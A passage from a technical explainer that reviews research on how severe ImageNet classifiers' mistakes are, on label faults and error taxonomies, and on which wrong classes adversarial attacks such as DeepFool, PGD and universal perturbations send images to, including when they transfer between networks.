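where $m$ is the number of ImageNet classes beneath the lowest common ancestor. A severity of 6.64 therefore corresponds to an ancestor that covers about 100 classes, and 6.54 to one that covers about 93. (These are geometric means, because the average is over logarithms.)

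Two dog breeds whose closest shared ancestor is "dog" are $\log_2 120$, or 6.9, apart. This is more than either network's average, so an average of 6.6 could come from a network that mostly confuses dogs with other dogs. It could also come from a mix of very close and very distant mistakes.

### Predicting confusions from a network's weights

In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus and colleagues tried to use a network's weights to explain why it confuses some pairs of classes and not others, which average distances don't explain.

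The study trained eight networks on mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Some, such as DenseNet and EfficientNet, were convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns and combine them. Others were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. Each network yielded two tables of class similarities. One came from the cosines between the class templates in its last layer, and the other from its confusion matrix, which counts the test images for each pair of true and predicted classes.

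Filus and colleagues turned each table into a maximum spanning tree to keep only the strongest similarities. This tree is the set of links with the greatest total similarity that connects every class without forming a loop, so 100 classes need 99 links. They also tried dividing the classes into clusters first and building a tree inside each one.

The main measure, Similarity Depth, is the average WordNet depth of the lowest common ancestor over all the links in the template tree. A link between two kinds of retriever would contribute 17, and one between a golden retriever and a garbage truck would contribute 4. A network scores high when the classes it links share a specific category.

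| Source of the similarities | Similarity Depth, without clustering |
|---|---|
| WordNet itself, by three formulas | 8.52 to 8.56 |
| Eight networks trained on mini-ImageNet | 7.08 to 7.64 |
| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 7.68 |
| CLIP, trained on images paired with text | 7.82 |

The networks' scores came fairly close to those from WordNet's own similarities, although most of the networks had learned from images and class labels alone. DINOv2 is the most striking case because it learned without labels. Neither DINOv2 nor CLIP has a layer of class weights for these 100 classes, so Filus and colleagues compared average features instead. They give no score for random links, but it would probably be much lower, because random links would often join an animal to a manufactured object, and the most specific WordNet category those two share is "whole", at depth 4.

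Filus and colleagues describe depths of 7 to 8 as specific, but the categories at those depths are broad. In their example paths, depth 7 is "animal" or "container" and depth 8 is "chordate" or "wheeled vehicle". An average can also hide a wide spread. If half the links in a tree joined close relatives at depth 12 and half joined unrelated things at depth 3, the average depth would be 7.5.

Similarity Graph Compliance counts the links that appear in both the template tree and the confusion tree, to relate the templates to actual mistakes. Dividing this count by the number of links in the confusion tree gives the share of confusions that the templates explain. The share of perceived similarities that lead to confusions is the same count divided by the number of links in the template tree. A looser version counts a link if any path connects its two classes in the other graph.

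Networks with a higher Similarity Depth generally had higher compliance, especially when compliance was measured as the share of similarities that lead to confusions. If that holds up, an engineer could predict many of a network's mistakes from its weights before testing it. But the evidence is thin. The paper shows the relationship only in plots of eight networks, and without clustering their depths differ by no more than 0.56. Changing only the clustering method moves DenseNet's depth from 6.66 to 7.36. The paper also lists ResNet-18 among its models but reports depths for ResNet-152.

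Individual links suggest how distant classes become confused. One network linked the robin to the stage, perhaps because photographs of both have open sky in the background and some instruments on a stage resemble branches. Another linked a hunting dog to a lion, the lion to an arctic fox, the fox to a white wolf and the wolf to a malamute. Neighbours in this chain have similar coats, but the lion is a cat placed among members of the dog family.

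### Faulty labels and several objects in one image

"Tabby" was a correct label for the cat beside the washing machine, and it counted as a mistake only because ImageNet gives each image one label. In 2020, Shankar and colleagues had experts review 20,000 of the 50,000 validation images, and the experts found more than one valid label for about a fifth of those they reviewed. These labels can be used to compute multi-label accuracy, which accepts any class that the experts consider correct.

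*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) used these labels to examine ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion parameters. Its ordinary top-1 accuracy was 89.5%, and its multi-label accuracy was 96.3%. That left 676 apparent mistakes, and the five researchers reviewed all of them as a panel.

In 221 cases, the model had given an answer that no earlier model had given for that image, so nobody had checked it. The panel decided that in 140 of these cases the answer was correct or the original label was at fault. A second round, which also reopened decisions by the earlier experts, brought the total to 298. So 44% of the apparent mistakes were not clear mistakes, even though the count had already been corrected for images with several objects. With the remaining 378 mistakes, ViT-3B's multi-label accuracy was 97.9%, or about one error in fifty images,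 compared with about one in ten by the usual measure.

Some of the disputed answers were more precise than the labels. The picture in the title shows unbaked bagels, which are labelled "dough" in ImageNet and which the model classified as "bagel". An insect labelled "bee" was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. The model also classified a yellow car with no obvious markings as "taxi". The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same car model and licence plate design.

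Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 ImageNet validation images that also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set, each with a different label there. Most either belong to classes that are hard to tell apart, such as two dog breeds, or show several objects. Where expert labels were available, about two-thirds of the conflicting training labels were also acceptable.

These faults distort every measure of severity that relies on a single label per image. A photo of an ox in front of a fence is labeled "ox", so the answer "fence" counts as a semantically distant mistake even though it is correct.

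### The mistakes that remain

The panel sorted the 378 real mistakes into four categories. In a **fine-grained** mistake, the model confuses two similar classes, such as a wall clock and a sundial. In a **fine-grained mistake outside the vocabulary**, the image contains something that has no ImageNet class, and the model predicts a similar class. For example, it labeled a chinchilla a hamster in an image whose correct label was "syringe". A **spurious correlation** is a prediction that seems to be based on the surroundings, such as "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer. A **non-prototypical** mistake involves an unusual example of the true class, such as a stove that the model labeled a hamper.

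They also called a mistake "major" if someone who understands the class definitions would find it obviously wrong. They reviewed mistakes by ViT-3B and a more accurate model, Greedy Soups, plus a sample of ViT-3B's mistakes on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of images for the same classes.

| | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups | ViT-3B on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes reviewed | 378 | 249 | 53 |
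| Fine-grained | 64.0% | 69.1% | 66.0% |
| Fine-grained, outside the vocabulary | 14.3% | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | 12.9% | 15.1% |
| Non-prototypical | 7.9% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| Major | 40.7% | 35.7% | 41.5% |

For ViT-3B, 78% of the mistakes were fine-grained in one way or the other, and 41% were major, so at least 19% must have been both. A classifier can therefore confuse two closely related classes and still make a mistake that an informed person would never make. A class hierarchy measures only how similar the classes are in meaning, not whether the mistake is understandable.

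Distance in WordNet only partly matched the panel's judgments. The panel called 81% of mistakes fine-grained when the true and predicted classes had the same WordNet parent, and still 54% when their closest shared ancestor was three steps up. Goblets and vases are four steps from their shared ancestor, but the panel called mistaking one for the other fine-grained.

The mistakes were spread across many classes, and most confused pairs occurred only once or twice. The two most common pairs, the American chameleon with the green lizard and the Madagascar cat with the indri (both lemurs), occurred five times each. Some of the spurious correlations could be traced to the training images. ViT-3B classified a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel, and the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

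### Error types across 962 models

A panel can review two models but not hundreds. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, replaced it with a program and ran that on 962 models. The program checks each wrong answer against six possible explanations, from the least serious to the most serious, and stops at the first one that fits:

1. The predicted class includes the true one. "Tusker" means any animal with tusks, so it is acceptable for an African elephant.
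2. The predicted object is in the picture, but the original label omits it.
3. The predicted and true classes belong to the same group of similar classes. The researchers defined 161 such groups by hand, according to whether an untrained person could reasonably confuse the members.
4. The picture shows something outside the ImageNet classes, and the answer names a close relative. To check this, the program uses CLIP to find similar training images and to compare possible names for the object.
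5. The picture is one of 36 that Vasudevan and colleagues had marked as non-prototypical.
6. The predicted class often appears in photographs with the true one, as skis do with ski masks.

Any mistake left over is a "model failure". The first two explanations concern the labels, so the program treats those answers as correct.

Missing labels alone accounted for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors, and the share grew as accuracy rose. Of the errors that remained after both label checks, up to 88% for organisms and 50% for artefacts were confusions within a group of similar classes. Each group has at most 31 of the 1,000 classes, so only a few per cent of wrong answers would land in the right group if they were spread evenly. The abundance of dogs in ImageNet can't account for the much higher rates observed.

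Model failures became a smaller share of the errors as accuracy rose. For artefacts, the decline was about three times as steep above roughly 80% top-1 accuracy as below it. In the best models, the program could explain up to 85% of the errors left after the label checks and 95% of all top-1 errors. At equal accuracy, model failures also made up a smaller share of the errors in models trained on more images.

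This conflicts with the finding by Bertinetto and colleagues that mistakes had not become milder. One reason may be that at the time of their 2019 comparison, most well-known networks were still at or below about 80% accuracy, where the steep decline begins. Their measure also counts "fence" for an ox as a distant mistake. As accuracy rises, such answers make up more of the apparent errors, which could keep average severity high even as the real mistakes become milder. The newer result is the better guide to today's classifiers.

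The program always chooses the least serious explanation that fits a mistake, but that explanation may be wrong. For example, two classes may often appear together even if the surroundings had nothing to do with a particular mistake. Peychev and colleagues compared the program's classifications with the panel's on ViT-3B's 378 mistakes. The program left 62 unexplained and agreed with the panel on 73% of the others. It matched the panel on 192 of 242 fine-grained mistakes, but on only 7 of the 52 that the panel had attributed to spurious correlations. Its figures for spurious correlations, which reach 15% of errors on artefacts, are therefore much less reliable than its figures for fine-grained mistakes.

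Model failures, which are mistakes the program could not explain, also differ from major mistakes, which people judged obviously wrong. Model failures made up 16% of ViT-3B's mistakes, while major mistakes made up 41%.

The mix of errors depends on the images as well as on the model. Peychev and colleagues ran most of the same checks on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs. Its makers chose photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong, from 200 classes that are hard to mistake for one another. On these photographs, confusions within a group made up at most 47% of the errors on organisms, and even for the best models the program could explain only about half of all errors. A classifier whose mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs are nearly all mild can therefore make many severe ones on photographs chosen to be difficult.

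### Severity and accuracy on unfamiliar images

Mild mistakes may be a sign that a classifier relies on the right features. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises ostriches by their long necks and legs. When it is wrong, it will probably predict a flamingo or a crane. A model that relies on the grass in the background may predict a lion. A drawing of an ostrich still shows the neck and legs but may leave out the grass, so the first model should do better on drawings.

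To test this, they compared 75 models: the 36 classifiers trained on ImageNet and 39 vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, as CLIP does. They measured each model's accuracy and mistake severity on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and its accuracy on five other sets of images. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on each new set that a straight line accounts for. A value of 1 means a perfect fit.

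| New images | $R^2$ using ImageNet accuracy | $R^2$ using ImageNet severity |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 0.27 | 0.92 |

ImageNet accuracy was the better predictor for photographs much like the originals. For the other four sets, it was nearly useless across the whole group of models, while severity predicted well.

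Most of this advantage comes from comparing the two families of models. ResNet-50 got 73% of ImageNet photographs right but only 36% of the images in ImageNet-R. The version of CLIP built on a similar network got 58% and 56%. Training on ImageNet had raised ResNet-50's score there, while CLIP had not trained on it directly. Mistake severity put the two in the right order for ImageNet-R, with CLIP's mistakes less severe (6.33) than ResNet-50's (6.54).

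Within either family, plain accuracy did about as well as severity. Among the classifiers trained on ImageNet, the $R^2$ on ImageNet-R was 0.80 for accuracy and 0.77 for severity. Among the vision-language models, it was 0.85 for accuracy and 0.87 for severity. So severity is useful mainly for comparing models that learned from different kinds of data. The sample also provides less independent evidence than its size suggests, because 30 of the 39 vision-language models are versions of one system, OpenCLIP.

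The result isn't specific to WordNet. Shi and colleagues built 75 other hierarchies by grouping classes according to each model's own features, and the severity of mistakes still correlated with accuracy on the four difficult sets, though less strongly than with WordNet. It is less certain that good features cause both the mild mistakes and the accuracy. In a simulation, a model that relied on a feature shared by related classes made milder mistakes and performed better when other features disappeared. But the researchers had designed the data to have that property, so the simulation illustrates their explanation without testing it. They also point out that a model that always chose the nearest wrong class would make very mild mistakes but have zero accuracy.

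ResNet-50 was wrong more often on drawings than on ImageNet photographs, and its mistakes were also further from the correct class. The typical shared ancestor for its mistakes covered about 93 classes on photographs, by the conversion above, and about 240 on drawings. For CLIP, the number rose only from about 80 to about 110.

These vision-language models date from about 2021 to 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The exact correlations may not hold for current systems.

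### Agreement with human mistakes

People and classifiers can agree by getting the same images wrong or by giving the same wrong answer. Most of the evidence is about the first kind of agreement.

If a person and a network each got 90% of images right and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. In 2020, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann measured how far agreement exceeded chance on a version of ImageNet with 16 classes. Vasudevan and colleagues report that convolutional networks were remarkably consistent with one another in that study, but agreed with people only slightly more than chance would predict. The networks tested are now dated, and the study doesn't cover confusions between breeds because its classes are broad ones such as "dog" and "car".

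Later models differ from people in the kinds of things they get wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues compared their two models with the best of the human experts from the earlier labelling project, on the same 1,000 images:

| | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human expert | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

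The expert's mistakes were concentrated among animals and other organisms, where telling species and breeds apart takes specialist knowledge. The models did almost equally well on organisms and objects. On objects, the expert beat Greedy Soups by only one image in 500, and one person can't represent people in general.

The major mistakes are the clearest evidence that models can be wrong in ways people are not. ViT-3B made 155 of them, on fewer than 1% of the images. Vasudevan and colleagues tested three other strong models, trained on different data or by different methods, on the same images. On 68 of the 155, at least two of them also made a major mistake. So strong models share many of the errors that people find obvious, much as the older networks resembled one another more than they resembled people.

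But the overlap is far from complete. Greedy Soups correctly classified 209 of the images that ViT-3B got wrong. Before the panel reviewed its new answers, it also appeared to misclassify 170 images that ViT-3B got right. A fine-tuned version of another model, CoCa, which was not used to select the 68 shared images, got 42 of them right.

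## Why different attacks lead to different wrong classes

An attack moves a correctly classified image across a boundary between two classes. The attack's objective determines which boundary the image crosses and how far past it the image goes. DeepFool stops at the first change of class. FGSM and PGD keep raising the loss until they reach their limit on the perturbation's size, and a universal perturbation has to work on thousands of images. These differences largely explain why some attacks turn a beagle into another hound and others turn it into something unrelated.

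### The nearest boundary

DeepFool is easiest to follow on a linear classifier, where the score of class $k$ is $f_k(x)=w_k\cdot x+b_k$. Here $w_k$ is a list of weights, one per pixel value, and $b_k$ is a constant. Let $c$ be the predicted class. To bring class $k$ level with $c$, an alteration $r$ must close the gap between their scores:

$$(w_k-w_c)\cdot r \ge f_c(x)-f_k(x).$$

The left side can't exceed $\lVert w_k-w_c\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert$, and it equals that only when $r$ points in the direction of $w_k-w_c$. The shortest alteration that works therefore has length

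$$d_k=\frac{f_c(x)-f_k(x)}{\lVert w_k-w_c\rVert}.$$

This is the distance to the boundary with class $k$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to calculate it for every class and choose the smallest. An invented example shows what can happen:

| Class | Score | Gap to true class | Size of weight difference | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 10 | – | – | – |
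| Similar class | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Dissimilar class | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

DeepFool moves this image into the dissimilar class, even though the similar class has a much higher score. The similar class can't become the top-scoring class along the way, because a step of 1.5 closes at most 0.75 of its gap.

Similar classes usually have a small score gap, which brings their boundary closer. But they also tend to have similar weights, so a change to the image that raises one score also raises the other, which moves the boundary farther away. Geometry alone doesn't determine which effect is larger, so whether DeepFool usually lands in a similar class has to be tested.

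The weights of real networks suggest why the score gap usually matters more than the weight difference. If two class templates in the last layer have the same length $L$ and a cosine similarity of $s$, their difference has length $L\sqrt{2(1-s)}$. In GoogLeNet, $s$ is 0.25 for eggnog and mixing bowls, so with equal score gaps, the boundary between them would be only about 15% further away than one between classes whose templates are at right angles. The weight differences in the table would require a cosine of about 0.98 between the true and similar classes if the dissimilar template were at right angles to the true one. This comparison is only a rough guide, because it uses distance at the last layer, while DeepFool measures distance in pixels.

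Real networks aren't linear, so DeepFool uses the gradients of the scores in place of the weights and recalculates them after each step. The nearest class can change from one step to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest alteration.

The nearest class also depends on how one measures the size of an alteration. If size means the largest change to any pixel value, the distance to a class's boundary is the score gap divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences. Suppose an image has four pixels and two classes each score 6 below the predicted class, with weight differences of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0, 0). The straight-line distances to their boundaries are 3 and 2, so the second class is nearer. The first class is nearer when size is measured by the largest pixel change, because the distances are then 1.5 and 2.

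### How often the second-place class wins

Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, ran untargeted attacks on three networks trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They recorded where each new class had ranked in the network's predictions for the unaltered image.

| Attack | New class was originally second | New class was originally second to fifth |
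|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 66–73% | 92–97% |
| FGSM | 30–41% | 58–74% |

A wrong class chosen at random would have been the network's second-ranked class only once in 364 cases, so both attacks strongly favour classes the network already ranked highly. However, the DeepFool figures may come from very few images. All those for ResNet-50 are whole multiples of 1/38, which would be unlikely in a sample of thousands.

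One reason for the pattern is the size of the gaps between a network's highest logit and the others. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that very small gaps were fairly common for the second-place class and increasingly rare for lower-ranked classes. A tiny alteration that changes the prediction is therefore most likely to change it to the second-place class.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020) give a related argument in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*. They assume that altering an image can change the output probabilities by at most a fixed multiple of the alteration's size. The smallest change in the probabilities that alters the answer moves half the gap between the top two classes from the first to the second, so the second-place class seems the easiest to reach. The argument makes this result plausible but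 doesn't prove it, because it uses the same multiple for every direction, and a network may respond much more strongly in some directions than in others, as in the example above.

They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, gradually increasing the limit on perturbation size and recording the new class of each image when it first became misclassified. On CIFAR-10, most of these images moved to the class originally ranked second. As the limit grew, FGSM sent more of them to the third, fourth and fifth classes, perhaps because its single large step overshot the nearest boundary. An attack that takes many small steps continued to favour the second-ranked class.

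### Attacks that keep raising the loss

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss. For the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x J=\sum_{k\ne y} p_k\,(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y),$$

where $y$ is the true class, $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. The gradient combines the directions towards all the wrong classes, and the likelier ones count for more.

In the earlier example, softmax gives the similar class a probability of 27% and the dissimilar class 0.2%. Although its weight difference is smaller, the similar class contributes about 19 times as much to the gradient as the dissimilar class. If the two directions are at right angles, an image that moves straight along the gradient enters the similar class at a distance of just over 2. DeepFool would move the same image into the dissimilar class at a distance of 1.5, which is a more severe mistake.

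In experiments the order is usually reversed, probably because FGSM and PGD don't stop at the first boundary. The loss depends only on the true class's probability, and it can keep rising long after another class has become the most probable. PGD recalculates the gradient at each step, so the image may pass through several classes. FGSM calculates the gradient once, and by the end of a large step that gradient may no longer accurately predict how the scores change.

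Ganeshan and colleagues show how much the objective matters. They ran PGD's step-by-step search with several objectives on ImageNet classifiers, using the same size limit and number of steps each time. These are their results for ResNet-152, with ranks averaged over the images that changed class:

| Objective | Fooling rate | New class's rank before the attack | Old class's rank after the attack |
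|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the strongest other class above the predicted one | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| Raise the loss on the predicted class | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| Move towards the least likely class | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| Disrupt the activations in every layer | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

The first two objectives have almost the same fooling rate, but the second, which disrupts the activations, moves images into classes that the network had ranked much lower. A random wrong class would have an average rank of about 500, so the second objective comes fairly close to a random choice. The average rank for the third objective would be 1,000 if every fooled image reached its target, so many must have ended up in other classes.

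The new class also depends on the network. On PNASNet-Large, a more accurate network, the new class's average rank before the attack was 59 for the first objective and 124 for the second. These averages don't measure how far apart the classes are in meaning, since the 20 classes ranked after "beagle" might all be dogs. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, built meaning into the attack itself by using the label hierarchy to create adversarial images.

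Requiring more confidence in the wrong answer also seems to change which class wins. In *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, the researchers tried to guess an image's original class from only its new class and the same attack's results on other images. For FGSM on AlexNet, their five best guesses included the original class 37% of the time, but only 22% when the new class had to reach a probability above 0.9. They suggest that the attack can't reach such high confidence in its usual class, so the image ends up in another. The test is indirect because it measures how predictable the change is, not how similar the two classes are.

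All these counts come from convolutional networks. For vision transformers, *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) includes cat pictures that look the same to a person but that a model classifies as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. The method looks for images whose internal representations match, so these examples show that a small alteration can change the classification to a distant class, but not how often an untargeted attack would do so.

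### One perturbation for every image

In a linear classifier, a universal perturbation $v$ changes the score of class $k$ to

$$f_k(x+v)=f_k(x)+w_k\cdot v.$$

The added term $w_k\cdot v$ doesn't depend on the image. If $v$ raises the score for "teapot" by 5, it does so for photographs of dogs, trucks and mushrooms. The classes with the largest increases can therefore become the predictions for images that have nothing in common.

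Real networks show a similar pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet in which an arrow runs from each class to the class where most of its images ended up. The graph split into separate groups, and in each group most arrows pointed to a single class. They called these classes "dominant labels" and suggested that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images. The method does not explicitly favour these classes, since each step only crosses the nearest boundary.

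*FG-UAP* (2022) found the same concentration with a later universal attack. A very large share of the altered images landed in a few classes, and the most common was the class the network assigned to the perturbation alone. This fits the linear explanation, in which the perturbation favours the same classes whatever the image shows.

The image still has some influence, because its own scores $f_k(x)$ remain in the sum. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) built the same kind of graph for VOC2012, a dataset with far fewer classes than ImageNet. Some classes again dominated, but there were also strong links within categories, such as between cats and dogs.

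### Seven attacks on the same images

Mopuri and colleagues compared seven attacks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images that the networks had classified correctly. Two of the attacks, GD-UAP and one by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, were universal perturbations. GD-UAP requires no photographs because its perturbation is optimized to strongly activate every layer. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 10, except for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which have no fixed size limit.

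FR@K is the share of images whose original class leaves the top K after an attack. The table gives the area under the curve of FR@K for K from 1 to 100. This area is larger when an attack pushes the original class further down the ranking.

| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
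| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Least likely class, in small steps | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GD-UAP | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

DeepFool never pushed the original class below third place, and Mopuri and colleagues report that it almost always swapped the top two classes. PGD often pushed the original class down dozens of places.

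The low area for DeepFool doesn't by itself show that the new class is close to the old one. Two classes are tied for first place at a boundary, so an attack that stops just beyond it normally leaves the old class in second place, whatever the new class is. In the worked example, the dissimilar class would give the same FR@K result as the similar one. The observed swap of the top two classes is stronger evidence, although the scene-recognition study found a lower rate, with the new class coming from second place in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases.

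QI-Wup measures semantic damage more directly. It is the share of images whose new class is far from the old one in WordNet, so images whose class doesn't change count as zero. Universal perturbations scored highest, even though they left the class of some images unchanged. Among the attacks that alter each image separately, the least-likely-class attack scored highest, FGSM and PGD also scored high, and DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner scored lowest. DeepFool changed the class of nearly every image, so its low score is good evidence that its mistakes are mild.

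Universal perturbations lead to wrong classes far from the true one partly because they push images into a limited set of dominant classes. After the universal perturbation by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, GoogLeNet assigned the 50,000 validation images to only 17% of the 1,000 classes, so many images couldn't be assigned to a class similar to their true one.

Attacks on one photograph of a mixing bowl produced a range of wrong classes. DeepFool changed GoogLeNet's prediction to "eggnog", which is visually similar. Classes from the other attacks included "thimble", "wine bottle", "wool" and "viaduct".

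The ranking of the networks depends on the measure. ResNet-152 was damaged the least as measured by QI-Wup but the most as measured by QI-Vis, which compares the class templates in a network's last layer. The QI-Vis result is hard to interpret because the similarities come from each network's own templates, while the threshold of 0.1 comes from GoogLeNet.

We can infer little about the Carlini-Wagner attack in general from this result, because Mopuri and colleagues chose a weak variant to keep its average alteration comparable with those of the other attacks. The attack's results varied a lot with the learning rate, which controls how far the search moves at each step. Higher rates increased the damage on all three measures but visibly distorted the images. The attack's confidence margin can also push an image well past the first boundary, so a different setting could give very different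 wrong classes.

### Dogs that remain dogs

Mopuri and colleagues also tested the sled dog remark by Kurakin and colleagues. They took 800 validation images from 117 dog classes, attacked GoogLeNet, and counted how many images it then classified as another kind of dog. The share was high for attacks that alter each image separately. For strong attacks such as PGD, they appear to report a share above 85%, compared with 11.6% by chance.

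This is consistent with PGD's large effect on the ranking. With 117 dog classes, the correct class for a beagle image can fall dozens of places and still have only other dogs above it. An attack can therefore remove nearly all the evidence for the right breed while leaving the evidence for "dog" largely intact.

The result supports the remark for dogs, but it may not extend to other classes, because most of them have far fewer similar classes in ImageNet. An attack that moves the prediction for a beagle 20 places down the ranking can still yield another hound, while the same attack on a teapot would yield a dissimilar object.

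Mopuri and colleagues found that universal perturbations also caused dogs to be misclassified as other breeds of dog, even though these perturbations send many kinds of images to the same dominant classes. This is weaker evidence that the mistakes are sensible, because if one of the dominant classes were a dog breed, many dogs would land there along with many trucks and mushrooms. To rule this out, we would need to know how often images of other things were also classified as dogs.

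### Predicting the wrong class

If images tend to move to nearby classes, it should be possible to predict where they will land before attacking them. In *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) tried this with FGSM, comparing four ways to measure the distance between classes. The best one links each image to its nearest neighbours and counts the links on the shortest route to an image of the other class.

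For each true class, they gave nearby classes a higher predicted probability. They added up each class's probabilities over all true classes and selected the four classes with the highest totals. On MNIST, 55.3% of adversarial images landed in these four classes, as did 64.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 99.9% and 94.4% for two networks.

Each dataset has ten classes, so four classes chosen at random would be right about 40% of the time. The MNIST result is only modestly better than that. The striking CIFAR-10 results mainly show that FGSM sent nearly every image to four classes. This could be because those classes are close to the others, or because they are dominant classes of the kind that universal perturbations reveal.

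Pan and colleagues also proposed a "forbidden distance", beyond which an attack can't move an image. The average distance moved stayed below it in all four networks, though individual images may have moved further. They found that a larger alteration isn't always more harmful. One network classified a frog correctly, misclassified it as a deer after a small alteration, and classified it as a frog again when the alteration was twice as large.

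### Networks trained to resist attacks

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, examined 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. They attacked the networks with an improved version of PGD and averaged the resulting confusion matrices. A few pairs of classes accounted for most of the mistakes, and the networks generally confused each pair in both directions. Some pairs were close in meaning, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. Others, such as planes and ships, deer and frogs, and deer and birds, are alike mainly in their backgrounds.

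The networks also failed on many of the same images. Under attack, the 17 most robust networks all misclassified 2,471 of the 10,000 test images and all classified 3,319 correctly. Birds, cats, deer and dogs were the most vulnerable, while vehicles and horses were more often safe. Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Every network classified a ship in the air as a plane, and a golf cart and an ambulance as trucks, although the dataset labels the last two as cars.

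The small number of wrong classes resulted partly from the attack. Schwinn and colleagues designed a loss that adds random noise to the network's outputs during the search, so that the attack explores more directions. They compared the destination classes on only one network, where this attack reached noticeably more classes than the standard one. The standard attack had failed completely on cars and trucks. The new attack also lowered accuracy on all 19 networks, though by less than 1.5 percentage points on 17 of them. The comparison of classes shows only whether any image of one class moved to another, so the additional classes may have received very few images.

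## Adversarial images shown to a second model

An attack's objective involves only the network used to make the adversarial image, so it doesn't determine which wrong class a second network will choose when the image transfers. Ozbulak and colleagues recorded those choices for seven ImageNet networks. The second network most often chose a class that it had already ranked highly for the unaltered photograph.

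### Seven networks and 289,244 transfers

Five of the networks were convolutional (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121), and two were vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Large). Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the validation images that all seven classified correctly, which left 19,025 of the 50,000.

The altered images came from an earlier study by the same group, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021). They aimed each attack at a randomly chosen wrong class and, if it failed, picked another, up to five times. After each step of an attack, they showed the image to the other six networks and saved the versions that fooled a second network with the smallest alteration.

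The adversarial images came from two attacks. PGD ran for 50 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 38 on a scale of 255. The Carlini-Wagner attack used a confidence margin of 20.

PGD produced 173,549 successful transfers and Carlini-Wagner 115,695, for a total of 289,244. The pair-by-pair counts that Ozbulak and colleagues plot add up to exactly this total, so it counts every successful combination of photograph, attack, source network and second network. One photograph can therefore count up to 84 times, and the average is about 15.

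How often adversarial images fooled a second model depended heavily on the pair of networks. PGD images made with ViT-Large fooled ViT-Base 67.2% of the time, while those made with VGG-16 fooled ViT-Large only 2.4% of the time.

### The second network's own top five

For each transfer, Ozbulak and colleagues checked whether the new class was among the second network's top-5 classes for the unaltered image. The true class ranked first, so only four wrong classes qualified, and a wrong class picked at random would be one of them 0.4% of the time. The new class was one of the four in 71.1% of transfers, and it ranked second or third in 59.6%.

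The paper's text and table give different figures for this result. The text gives a count of 215,717, which would be 74.6% of the total, but the table gives 71.1%. The table's separate figures for PGD (71.5%) and Carlini-Wagner (70.5%) are consistent with an average of 71.1%. A count of 205,717 would give the same percentage, so the text probably has one wrong digit.

The share varies with the second network:

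| Second network | Organisms: new class in top 5 | Artefacts: new class in top 5 | Canines classified as other canines | Birds classified as other birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.8% | 83.8% | 81.7% | 71.1% |
| SqueezeNet | 75.4% | 71.0% | 80.2% | 65.3% |
| VGG-16 | 68.7% | 66.0% | 85.5% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.3% | 71.5% | 91.0% | 76.6% |
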